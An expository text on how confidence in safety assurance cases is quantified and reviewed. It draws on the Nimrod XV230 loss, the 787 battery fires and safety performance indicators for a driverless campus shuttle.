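In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Eight good results and no bad ones give a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Eighty-nine good results and nine bad ones give 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. The expected probability is belief plus half the uncertainty, which is 0.9 in both cases, but the first claim needs more tests, while the second needs an investigation into the nine bad results. The calculation for the top claim also produces an opinion with these three values.

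*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for applying subjective logic to a whole argument diagram. "Compositional" means that the opinion about each claim depends only on the opinions about the elements connected to it and on the links between them. The analyst gives each link two opinions, one on how far to believe the conclusion if its support is true and one on how far to believe it if the support is false. Separate rules cover subclaims that must all hold, alternatives of which one is enough, and several sources of evidence about one claim. The analyst can leave an assumption attached, so that the result reads "safe if the assumption holds", or include the belief in the assumption in the calculation and mark it as used so that nobody discounts for it twice.

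In their worked example, each link passes on belief of 0.95 and uncertainty of 0.05 when its support is true.

| Evidence at the bottom | Belief in the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully believed | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Completely uncertain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even perfect evidence leaves 0.14 of uncertainty, all of it from doubts about the reasoning. Counting these doubts is an improvement on methods that assess only the evidence. However, one claim in the example has no evidence in any of the three runs, and the result of 0.86 includes no penalty for this. The claim supports a conclusion that another claim already supports, so the rule for combining sources ignores it. If the author added the second line of support because the first was not enough, 0.86 is too high.

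Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rules assume independent evidence, and that this assumption is often false, for example when several measures of a detector come from one set of images. They also leave open how analysts should form all the opinions about links. The example shows how to do the calculation, but its inputs are illustrative, so it can't show that the answers are right.

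### What the NASA review found

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a closely related theory, and one used weighted averages. The inventors of eight said their techniques could help people decide whether a system was safe or secure enough to use.

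Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's published example and then changed it slightly. They kept the original weights and rules where possible, so that the inventors could not easily accuse them of misusing the technique. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable for building variants.

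One technique, by Ayoub and colleagues, uses Dempster's rule to combine several items of evidence about one hazard, then averages the results across hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended its example to 21 hazards. Formal proofs gave each of the first 20 a "sufficiency" (support for the claim) of 0.8, and tests and a fault tree gave the last one 0.815. With equal weights, the top claim's sufficiency was 0.801.

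They then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20, so the proof did not show what it was meant to. They changed the scores for that evidence from 0.8 for the claim and 0.1 against to 0.05 for and 0.9 against. The top claim's sufficiency fell only to 0.765. In another variant, service records showed hazard 21 occurring far more often than its limit allowed, and the top claim's sufficiency was still 0.777. The technique's inventors had rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. By that test, all three arguments were acceptable, because each had an uncertainty of about 0.1.

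The last variant kept the faulty proof but merged the first 19 hazards into one, leaving the system and the evidence unchanged. Graydon and Holloway report that the sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079 and that the argument became unacceptable.

That figure appears to be an arithmetic slip. The three remaining scores, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, total 1.665, and dividing by the original 21 hazards gives 0.079. Dividing by three, as the technique's formula requires, gives 0.555. A fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is still large for a change of labels, so the objection holds in a weaker form. But the corrected uncertainty is only 0.075, so the argument would still be acceptable by the inventors' own test, even with the faulty proof.

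A technique by Cyra and Górski erred in the other direction because it multiplies confidence values. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 20 hazards. The analyst was certain that four were under control, had very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about the other three. The technique calculated very low confidence in the system's safety. It calculated the same for an argument with almost no evidence about one hazard, so a regulator could not reject the second argument without also rejecting the first.

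In the published example of a Bayesian technique by Zhao and colleagues, 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Raising confidence in completeness to 99.9% increased confidence in safety only to 90.0%. Even when confidence in completeness was cut to 0.1%, meaning that the analyst was almost sure hazards were missing, confidence in safety was still 86.4%.

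Other techniques went wrong before any figures reached the top claim. One first summarised how often failures happened separately from how severe they were, so it could not distinguish a system whose worst failure was among its rarest from one whose worst failure was its most common, although the second carried about a million times the risk. Another scored a hazard log, the record of identified hazards, partly by whether there was information on the competence of the people who compiled it, so two engineers could earn full marks even if that information showed a history of incompetence.

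The inventors had offered little evidence that their techniques gave trustworthy answers. Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical assessments. In one, 31 students judged small arguments, and the technique's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as those judgements differed from the students' earlier ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same judgements to set the technique's scales. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

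A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but it doesn't show how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might be right often enough to be useful, but they want its inventors to demonstrate this with experiments or historical records. They object to relying on an untested use of probability theory or Dempster-Shafer theory when deciding whether to put a dangerous system into service, but they do not claim that either theory is wrong.

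### Calculating only after the argument has passed review

Bloomfield and Rushby published a new method in December 2025 and argue that it escapes these counterexamples. Reviewers must first judge every step of the argument sound and resolve every defeater, or accept it as a negligible residual doubt. Only then does anyone calculate. For each step,

confidence in the claim = combined confidence in the subclaims × confidence in the inference × confidence in the side-claim.

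If these are 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, confidence in the claim is their product, 0.684. How to combine confidence in the subclaims depends on why the step has more than one. The table shows the result of each possible rule for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reasons to believe the same claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |
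| Reasons that largely overlap | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, weighted by share of risk (here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.865 |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply, judging each on the condition that the earlier ones are true (here 0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |

The choice of rule can matter more than the evidence, since nearly the same figures give anything from 0.55 to 0.997. The top row shows why a wrong choice could be tempting. If somebody treated the shuttle's three subclaims about stopping as independent reasons to believe C2, each at 0.95, confidence in C2 would be 0.9999. It would still be 0.998 if confidence in the braking claim were only 0.05. The formula does not prevent this mistake, but Bloomfield and Rushby's written justification for each step should.

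The new method handles the incomplete hazard list well. It treats completeness as a side-claim, so it multiplies confidence in the other subclaims by confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the other subclaims, confidence in the top claim is 89.9% when confidence in completeness is 99.9%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

It also works for merged hazards if the weights are real shares of the risk. The merged hazard then carries the combined weight of the original 19, and the result stays at 0.765. Bloomfield and Rushby instead reply that arguments usually divide naturally and that confidence in each part would change with the division. The argument from weights seems stronger, but someone has to estimate each hazard's share of the risk, and it is easy to use equal weights instead.

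The faulty proof is harder for the method to handle. Hazards cover separate parts of the risk, so the method takes a weighted average, and with equal weights the top claim gets 0.765, the same as before. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their rules are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They answer that reviewers would never have judged a claim with confidence of 0.05 to be true, so the case would have gone back for correction before anyone calculated its confidence. Only the review, then, protects against the faulty proof.

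A less obvious weakness could pass the review. Suppose the claims for 20 hazards each have a confidence of 0.95 and the claim for one more has 0.6, which the reviewers accept as just good enough. The equally weighted average is 0.933, only 0.017 lower than if all 21 were at 0.95. Yet the probability that all 21 claims are true is at most 0.6. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to show weak claims like this, and they will if someone reads the figure for each claim and not just the one at the top. If nobody has noticed that the proof is faulty, its claim will have a confidence of about 0.8, and no calculation can reveal the mistake.

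What remains for the numbers to do is useful but modest. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using them to compare two arguments, to see where further evidence would help most, and to decide how much evidence a lower-risk system needs. They also give a formula that connects confidence to a decision:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong.

Suppose the engineers are 90% confident in their argument that the shuttle injures two people per million kilometres by failing to stop, and expect it to injure 20 if the argument is wrong. The overall expected figure is 3.8, nearly twice the limit in C1. Confidence that sounds high can therefore be too low when being wrong would mean many more injuries. The formula also needs an estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong, which the engineers can't get from the argument.

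### Doing without numbers

A method that marks claims only as true, false or uncertain avoids the averaging problem. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object that a number does not show how it was derived, so an estimate of 0.9 from ten years of records looks the same as a guess of 0.9. In their method, analysts may mark a claim as true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and both its source and the method behind it are trustworthy. They may also treat a claim as an assumption if somebody can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. They mark all other claims as uncertain.

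If the justification for a step is anything other than true, the claim above becomes uncertain, whether or not its subclaims are true. Hafver and colleagues apply this rule to software that looks for cracks in photographs. Tests show that the software finds as many cracks as experts do in the same photographs. But experts might find more when they inspect the structure in person, and that one doubt makes the top claim uncertain.

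With this method, averaging can't hide a failed subclaim. The disadvantage is that a trivial doubt can have the same effect as a serious one, so almost any honest case for a driverless car would come out as uncertain. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think an argument with remaining uncertainties needs more work. They have not yet tested the method on a real case.

### What practitioners do

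Few people who write safety cases for a living calculate confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases and averaged 16 years in system assurance. All 19 relied on review. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often drawn from standards such as UL 4600. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods, and one had a positive opinion.

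Some participants said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one too. Others did not know how to decide from a result of 0.82, or even 0.87, whether a system was ready. One expected difficulty convincing a regulator, who would ask for proof of a figure such as 86%. The participant who liked numerical methods had found that experts give useful judgements when they can correct a provisional figure instead of inventing one.

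Several researchers doubted that engineers can reliably turn evidence into numbers, and the shuttle's C3 shows why. The detector passed a test that a detector too poor for C3 would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. How confident the engineers should now be in C3 also depends on what they believed before the test, so they can't simply enter 0.95. Suppose a good enough detector would certainly pass and an inadequate one would pass 5% of the time. Engineers who thought the two equally likely before the test should now be 95% confident that the detector is good enough, while those who had given it a 20% chance should be only 83% confident.

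The researchers recruited the interviewees from their own professional networks, and 13 of the 19 were in North America, so the proportions may not hold across the industry. The popularity of review also does not show that it works. One participant thought that the profession trusts peer review too much, and the two readers who searched published safety cases for fallacies mostly found different ones from each other.

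Extra work was the most common barrier to assessing confidence, mentioned by 13 participants. Diemert and Weber later built a model to estimate that work for three numerical methods, including their own, Certus. In Certus, the analyst can express belief in words, using nine levels from "reject" to "certain". The model predicts the following times for an argument of about 350 nodes.

| Method | Hours if default settings suit four steps in five | Hours if the analyst sets everything by hand |
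|---|---|---|
| Certus | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 14 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 26 | 34 |

Diemert and Weber assumed that an analyst needs five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about an argument step. They say these figures come from intuition, and they did not time any analysts. The argument in the model has 132 items of evidence, so judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours estimated for Certus. Dempster-Shafer takes twice as long, mainly because the analyst rates each item twice, once for the decision and once for confidence in it, and the model allows five minutes for each rating. If the second rating took one minute, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 17.

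Five minutes is enough to check that somebody signed a document, but not to judge a track test report. If each item of evidence needed half an hour, Certus would take about 68 hours. A proper review includes most of that reading anyway, so adding the numbers may take less extra time than it seems. But an analyst who has only 13 hours will probably enter figures for reports that nobody has read closely.

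### What calibration would require

A method is well calibrated if the claims it rates at 0.9 turn out to be true about nine times in ten. Nobody has shown this for the top claims of safety cases. To check it, researchers would need many cases rated by the same method before the systems entered service, and would then have to find out which top claims were true.

The number of cases matters because good and bad calibration look alike in a small sample. Among 20 systems rated at 0.95, a well-calibrated method should be wrong about once. If the true figure were 0.90, the method would be wrong about twice, which is too small a difference to detect. With 200 systems, the expected numbers of errors are 10 and 20, which is usually enough to tell the two apart.

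Finding out whether a claim was true is harder still. Suppose a campus shuttle covers 50,000 km a year. By the 3/n rule, it would have to run for 30 years (1.5 million km) without an injury to show that it injures at most two people per million kilometres. A shuttle that injures people at five times that rate has a 61% chance of injuring no one in its first year, and researchers who counted injury-free years as successes would then record its assurance case as correct.

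Developers also keep most cases confidential because the cases contain trade secrets and admissions about remaining risks. The few published ones may be better than average. Developers often change or cancel systems that get low ratings, so even a complete archive would include few low-rated systems with observable outcomes.

Researchers can run some useful tests of methods for calculating confidence without waiting for accidents. Graydon and Holloway suggest having several analysts apply the same method to the same argument and comparing their results. If these differ widely, the method isn't measuring confidence. Agreement proves less, because a method that always gave the answer "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. They also suggest applying a method to different acceptable arguments for the same system, which should produce similar figures. An experimenter could add a version with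 a planted fault, such as citing the braking report for the wrong vehicle, and check whether confidence in the top claim falls sharply.

The people who supply the inputs can be tested too. Before the next track tests, the shuttle's engineers could write down how confident they are that the shuttle will stop within a certain distance on each slope, then compare those figures with the results. Checking dozens of such forecasts would take days rather than decades. Good forecasts of stopping distances would not prove that the engineers can judge whether a hazard list is complete. But if stops they rated at 95% succeeded only 70% of the time, nobody should base a calculation on their other estimates of 95%.

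## Why authors and reviewers believe weak cases

Skilled people write, review and sign off safety cases whose faults are often easy to see once somebody points them out. Some of these people hide what they know, but others sincerely believe the case because of how they came to write or read it. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is a well-documented example of both.

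### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to a bay beside one of the fuel tanks. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, and it ignited on a hot-air duct in the bay.

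Engineers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that it supplied in about 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Quite possibly nothing broke on the day, because if the overflow was the source, the duct and the valve that released the fuel both worked as designed, as *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, points out.

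New regulations in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had made all three changes, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod carried out the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser.

BAE Systems recorded the danger of fire from the duct as hazard H73. By the handover in 2004, the company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of these hazards, its engineers had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company led its customer and the adviser to believe it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell them how much was missing.

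QinetiQ and the ministry's team could both have found this out by reading the reports. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and approved the work too. It then rated the outstanding risks itself and marked H73 "tolerable". Anyone who saw these approvals would have assumed that three organisations had checked the case.

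*MASSC Issue 3* lists errors that people who worked on the aircraft could have corrected at once.

| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither |
| The duct is in use only while the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
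| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak figure in the Nimrod safety case was meant as a rate per aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. The people operating Nimrods at RAF Kinloss did not know that the safety case existed, so they could not check the figure. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to the safety case.

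Haddon-Cave blames a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a matter of writing down what everybody already knew. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft had carried all three changes only since about 1989. Counting the earlier years was like counting miles driven on old software. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, there was also a warning when part of the duct system ruptured on another Nimrod. By then the ministry had been making cuts for several years, and Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had pushed safety down its list of priorities.

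### Looking for support

Confirmation bias affects how people search for evidence and how they judge it. The search is biased almost by definition when somebody's task is to show that a system is safe. The bias in judgement is harder to notice because each decision can be reasonable. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, cite psychological research showing that people examine information less critically when it fits the conclusion they prefer.

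Suppose the campus shuttle makes 100 test stops, 10 of which fail because they are too long, and that 30% of both the failures and the passes have a measurement fault that justifies discarding them. If the engineers check every stop, they discard 30 and are left with 7 failures in 70, or 10%. If they check only the failures, they discard 3 and are left with 7 in 97, or 7.2%, which understates the failure rate even though each discard was justified.

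Nobody knows how large this effect is in real safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. A little later, Rae and Alexander knew of no direct study of how people interpret welcome and unwelcome safety information.

Authors also have a financial incentive to believe a weak case, because the developer or its customer usually pays them. Haddon-Cave observed that safety cases tend to support the conclusion the customer or designer wants. Even an honest consultant may stop looking for problems a little earlier if they expect to work for the same company next year.

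Problems are harder to fix when the safety case is written late, as they would have been if the shuttle's engineers had noticed the hedge after the university had published a timetable. The writer then has a strong reason to look for wording that excuses the problem instead of asking for a design change. Tim Kelly of the University of York calls the result an "apologetic safety case", in which something doesn't quite work as intended but there is always a reason why that is acceptable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates British nuclear sites, includes Kelly's warning in its guidance to inspectors. It also warns them about decisions that are made first and have an argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable "tagged on" afterwards.

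Reviewers also find it harder to spot flaws in a long safety case. Haddon-Cave complained of cases padded to justify an invoice or to impress by their bulk. A reviewer with 20 hours to read 1,200 pages can spend an average of one minute on each page, or about six minutes on a catastrophic hazard that fills six pages. Nuclear inspectors describe a related problem in which reviewers approve many documents one at a time, and everyone assumes the whole case is sound once the last one is signed. Even without padding, the case for a real system is so large that Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, wondered how reliably a human reviewer could evaluate it.

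### Activity that cannot reveal danger

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. The term covers only activities that somebody expected to be informative and that were carried out, so it excludes poster campaigns and tests that nobody ran.

Their clearest example is the Boeing 787. In January 2013, batteries on two of these aircraft overheated within nine days of each other, and one caught fire. The maker, GS Yuasa, had scanned every battery for manufacturing defects, but with settings too coarse to show them. It had also driven a nail through a cell in 2006 and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the other cells. That test used a development unit and was run below the battery's maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the subsystem, relied on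 GS Yuasa's conclusion. Boeing reviewed Thales's analysis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's. All four organisations seemed to agree that a short circuit would not spread, but they all depended on one documented nail test.

The official assessment was that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Two incidents occurred in the first 52,000 hours, or one per 26,000, which is about 385,000 times the assessed maximum.

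Sometimes the activity does reveal the danger, but people explain it away. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew tested whether the cement was sealing the well. The pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have stayed at zero, and the crew attributed the rise to a previously unknown "bladder effect". They then tested a different pipe and accepted that result, although the drill pipe was still under high pressure. The well blew out and 11 people died.

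NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they estimated the chance of a space shuttle losing a particular piece of insulating foam. Before the mission that preceded Columbia's final flight, they put the chance at 1%. They had left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated the chance at 10%. On Columbia's final flight, that piece of foam hit the wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle during re-entry.

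Approval from reviewers who can barely tell sound cases from unsound ones should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose reviewers approve 99% of sound cases and 95% of unsound ones. A manager who was 90% sure that a case was sound should be 90.4% sure after they approve it. But a manager who hears that independent experts have approved the case will probably become much more confident than that.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to blindness:

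- a strong prior belief that the system is safe
- more concern with compliance than with safety
- a definition of success as finding no problems
- a desire for certainty
- too little skill or information to do the work properly
- separation from the people who design or operate the system
- no time or money to fix what the work might find

The Nimrod's case had at least the first, second and sixth conditions on the list. Rae and Alexander offer the list as hypotheses because they chose four accidents and worked backwards. Projects without accidents may have the same conditions just as often. Researchers could check by counting how often safety work changes a design in ordinary projects.

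### What carries over to autonomous machines

A driverless car company can easily come to believe that its cars are "safe anyway". Uber's test cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. These companies also buy sensors and software from suppliers who test them for general use, so a safety case can rely on a chain of other people's conclusions, as happened with the 787 battery. Remote supervisors and mechanics know things about the vehicles that the people writing the safety case don't, just as the Nimrod's crews did.

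Haddon-Cave concluded that a case written with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is believable because an engineer could open the bay and see a hot duct where fuel could enter. The lesson applies poorly to a learned pedestrian detector, because nobody can find its weakness by inspecting it. A diligent team could write an honest case for the detector and still miss the danger.

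The Nimrod safety case involved a contractor, a customer and an adviser, any of whom could have stopped it. A robotaxi company may design the system, operate it and write the case itself, with no customer responsible for reviewing its reports. But it can start the case before building anything, instead of having to document a 30-year-old design.

### Leveson's critique and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016, in circulation since 2011), she compares them with other ways of certifying a system. Her main objection is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for support and neglect evidence against it. The regulator who reads their argument may then adopt the same outlook instead of opposing it. She also objects that there is little evidence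 that safety cases work better than other regimes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she identifies are similar to those Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case.

In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson limited the criticism to regimes that set goals and let the company decide how to meet them. It does not cover a final report on work done to a prescriptive standard.

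Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident condemned a culture of "paper safety", but its summary attributes the failure to incompetence, complacency and cynicism in producing that particular safety case. The review recommended keeping safety cases under the name "Risk Cases", with more focus on the main dangers. Some critics overstate its findings against safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

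In the same mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why confirmation bias doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs, if it is such a big problem. The 787 suggests that it or something similar sometimes does, since Boeing's authorised representatives and the FAA's engineers all missed the weakness in the battery assessment. This makes Ladkin's example less reassuring, but it also weakens the claim that the problem is specific to safety cases. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and saw no difference in how the assessors approached it.

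In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins agree with Leveson that the evidence that safety cases work is weak, but point out that the same is true of most safety activities. The useful question is therefore whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. They consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection, but reject the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development.

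The best argument for safety cases is that a reader can challenge a written claim. Any mechanic who read that the Nimrod's bay had a fire suppression system could have checked and found that it had none. A developer who follows a standard without stating why its methods are enough gives a critic much less to challenge. This advantage depends on somebody reading the case to find fault, and QinetiQ's signature shows that a company can pay for a review without getting one. Leveson's objection therefore applies more strongly to how organisations use safety cases than to writing the argument down.

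### Comparisons between regimes

Habli and colleagues found very little serious research on whether safety cases are worth their cost. The main study they discuss, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA, drew on published literature and interviews, so it mostly records what people believe about the method. Other reports describe successful projects that had safety cases but don't compare them with similar projects that had none.

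Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, observes that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea oil industry and have stopped since safety cases came in. This comparison has the same weakness as the figures for reportable accidents before and after Piper Alpha.

A proper comparison based on accident counts would be very hard. Suppose safety cases cut serious accidents from three to two per thousand plant-years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 39,000 plant-years under each regime, which would mean following 100 plants on each side for almost 400 years.

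Habli and colleagues therefore propose studying the intermediate steps, such as whether engineers who write a case understand their system better. They outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents required by DO-178C. One of their hypotheses is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but would reduce dangerous events for an aircraft that taxis by itself. This is plausible, because engineers already know what can go wrong with brakes, but it is untested, and Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would pay to test it.

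### Remedies and what supports them

British military rules now require work on the safety case to begin at the concept stage. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the first report must show that the planned aircraft could be managed safely. Before the ministry commits to buying the aircraft, a second report must show that risk analysis has influenced its design or selection. Researchers at York and Adelard were already recommending an early start by 2000. They had good reasons, but Habli and colleagues cite no trial comparing early cases with late ones. The main drawback of starting early is having to rewrite the case as the design changes.

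Separating authors from reviewers removes one motive for approving a weak case, but it doesn't give the reviewers a motive to read it. QinetiQ had not designed the Nimrod, but it still approved the aircraft's safety case. Separation can also do harm if it keeps the authors away from the engineers. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write its cases in-house because outside consultants often knew little about the aircraft, and Rae and Alexander list distance from designers as a cause of blindness. The sensible arrangement is for authors to work with the designers while reviewers stay separate. A company could also pay its reviewers for a written list of objections, each tied to a page of the case, which they couldn't produce without reading it.

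A reviewer can also be explicitly asked to argue that the system is unsafe. Squair, an engineer in the 2014 discussion, would have more faith in a case that took this approach, and wanted people to challenge safety claims before accepting them, as they would scientific hypotheses. Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" had a similar purpose. The evidence for this remedy is indirect and comes from research on how people judge welcome and unwelcome information. Researchers could test it directly and inexpensively by planting faults in a case, asking one group to assess the case and another to argue that the system is unsafe, and counting the faults each group finds.

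Finding a fault achieves little if nobody has to act on it. During Columbia's last flight, the engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the wing from outside sources, but the request was not pursued. Managers expected them to prove that the damage was dangerous. If a reviewer has the power to stop a release, the project has to show instead that it is safe to continue. The evidence for giving reviewers this power comes from accident histories, which show what happened without it but not how often it would have helped. The power may also go unused, as when the ministry's Nimrod team could have refused to sign but didn't. Reviewers will find it easier to use if the schedule includes time for changes. After the Nimrod review, the British government also announced a separate military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

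### Signs that the decision came first

Reviewers often receive a case after the company has decided to release the system. The table lists signs that the authors wrote the case to fit that decision. Most of the examples come from the accidents above and from problems that nuclear inspectors report. The first example is from a subsidised home insulation programme in Australia, in which four workers died.

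| Sign | Example | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The release date is fixed and the plan has no time for changes | Officials treated the programme's start date of 1 July 2009 as non-negotiable | The dates of the decision and of the main evidence |
| Serious hazards move to a list of future work | BAE Systems left H73 open at the handover | A deadline for each open hazard, and the reason release can't wait for it |
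| Every expert judgement favours release | Nuclear inspectors see this in cases with a "good news culture" | One judgement that led to extra work or expense |
| The team repeats failed tests but not successful ones | The Deepwater Horizon crew changed the test until they could accept the result | A log of every test, including discarded ones |
| An early assumption later appears as a fact | Authors assume that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive one fire | The evidence given where the claim first appears |
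| Operators don't recognise the system described | The Nimrod's duct was in use throughout the flight | An hour with someone who runs or repairs the machine |

An honest team can produce one or two of these signs by accident, and a careful author who knows the signs could avoid most of them. The dates are the hardest to explain away. If a company announced in March that its shuttle would open in September, and its engineers finished the hazard analysis in June, they knew while writing it which conclusion the company needed.

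## When the system in service departs from its case

An unchanged assurance case can be sound when a system enters service and false a year later. The developer may install new software, or send the system to a new city or into weather that the tests barely covered. People nearby may change their behaviour, as students might once they learn that a shuttle always stops. Some of the case's assumptions are wrong from the start, but nobody finds out until the system meets a situation that disproves them.

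One such assumption failed in flood water. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its operating conditions include all rain and fog, and that its cars tend to slow down as rain gets heavier. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company stopped its cars that same day from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still working on a permanent remedy in May. Narrowing the operating conditions is often the quickest way to make a case true again, because a company can do it before writing new software.

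Expanding to new places and vehicles challenges a case in a different way. The same letter to the regulator covers Waymo's expansion to areas including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable" to new environments, but validates it before starting driverless service in each new area.

### An indicator for each assumption

A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken in service to check whether a particular claim still holds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains that the idea comes from UL 4600. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it counts as evidence that the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting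 objects that the software classified with low confidence.

The shuttle's engineers could choose the following indicators for their branch about pedestrians. The figures are invented.

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People walk in front of the shuttle at most once every 10 km (C11) | Encounters per week | 90 in one week, or an average above 100 over four weeks | Review the recordings at 90; limit the shuttle to 15 km/h above 100 |
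| The software registers people at 12 m or more (C3) | People it first registers between 12 and 14 m | Six in four weeks | Limit the shuttle to 15 km/h until an engineer explains them |
| The sensors and software are the ones in the case (C5) | Version numbers at start-up | Any difference | Keep the shuttle in the depot |
| Ground staff keep the road clear of wet leaves (C9) | Braking in a test stop each morning | Below 3 m/s² | Sweep the road before service starts |

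The threshold of 90 encounters a week is below the 100 that C11 allows for the shuttle's weekly distance of about 1,000 km. Counts from the minibuses suggest that the real figure will be about 70. If it is, chance will push the count to 90 or more, causing a false alarm, in only about one week in 80. If students start stepping out for fun and the average rises to 150, the first week's count will almost certainly exceed 90. The expected number of injuries would then be three per million kilometres instead of two, and C1 would be false even though the sensors and brakes worked as well as before.

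The engineers should agree on the actions before service starts and name someone with the authority to carry them out. If they wait until the count is 104, they may find reasons to accept it.

C3 is harder to monitor. In 5,000 encounters a year, a detector ten times worse than C3 allows would miss only three people. The shuttle's software could not count these misses, because it has no record of a person it never registered. The engineers therefore count people whom the software registers only just in time, which should happen more often than misses. They could also have staff check a sample of recordings without seeing the software's output.

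### Cases that take in live data

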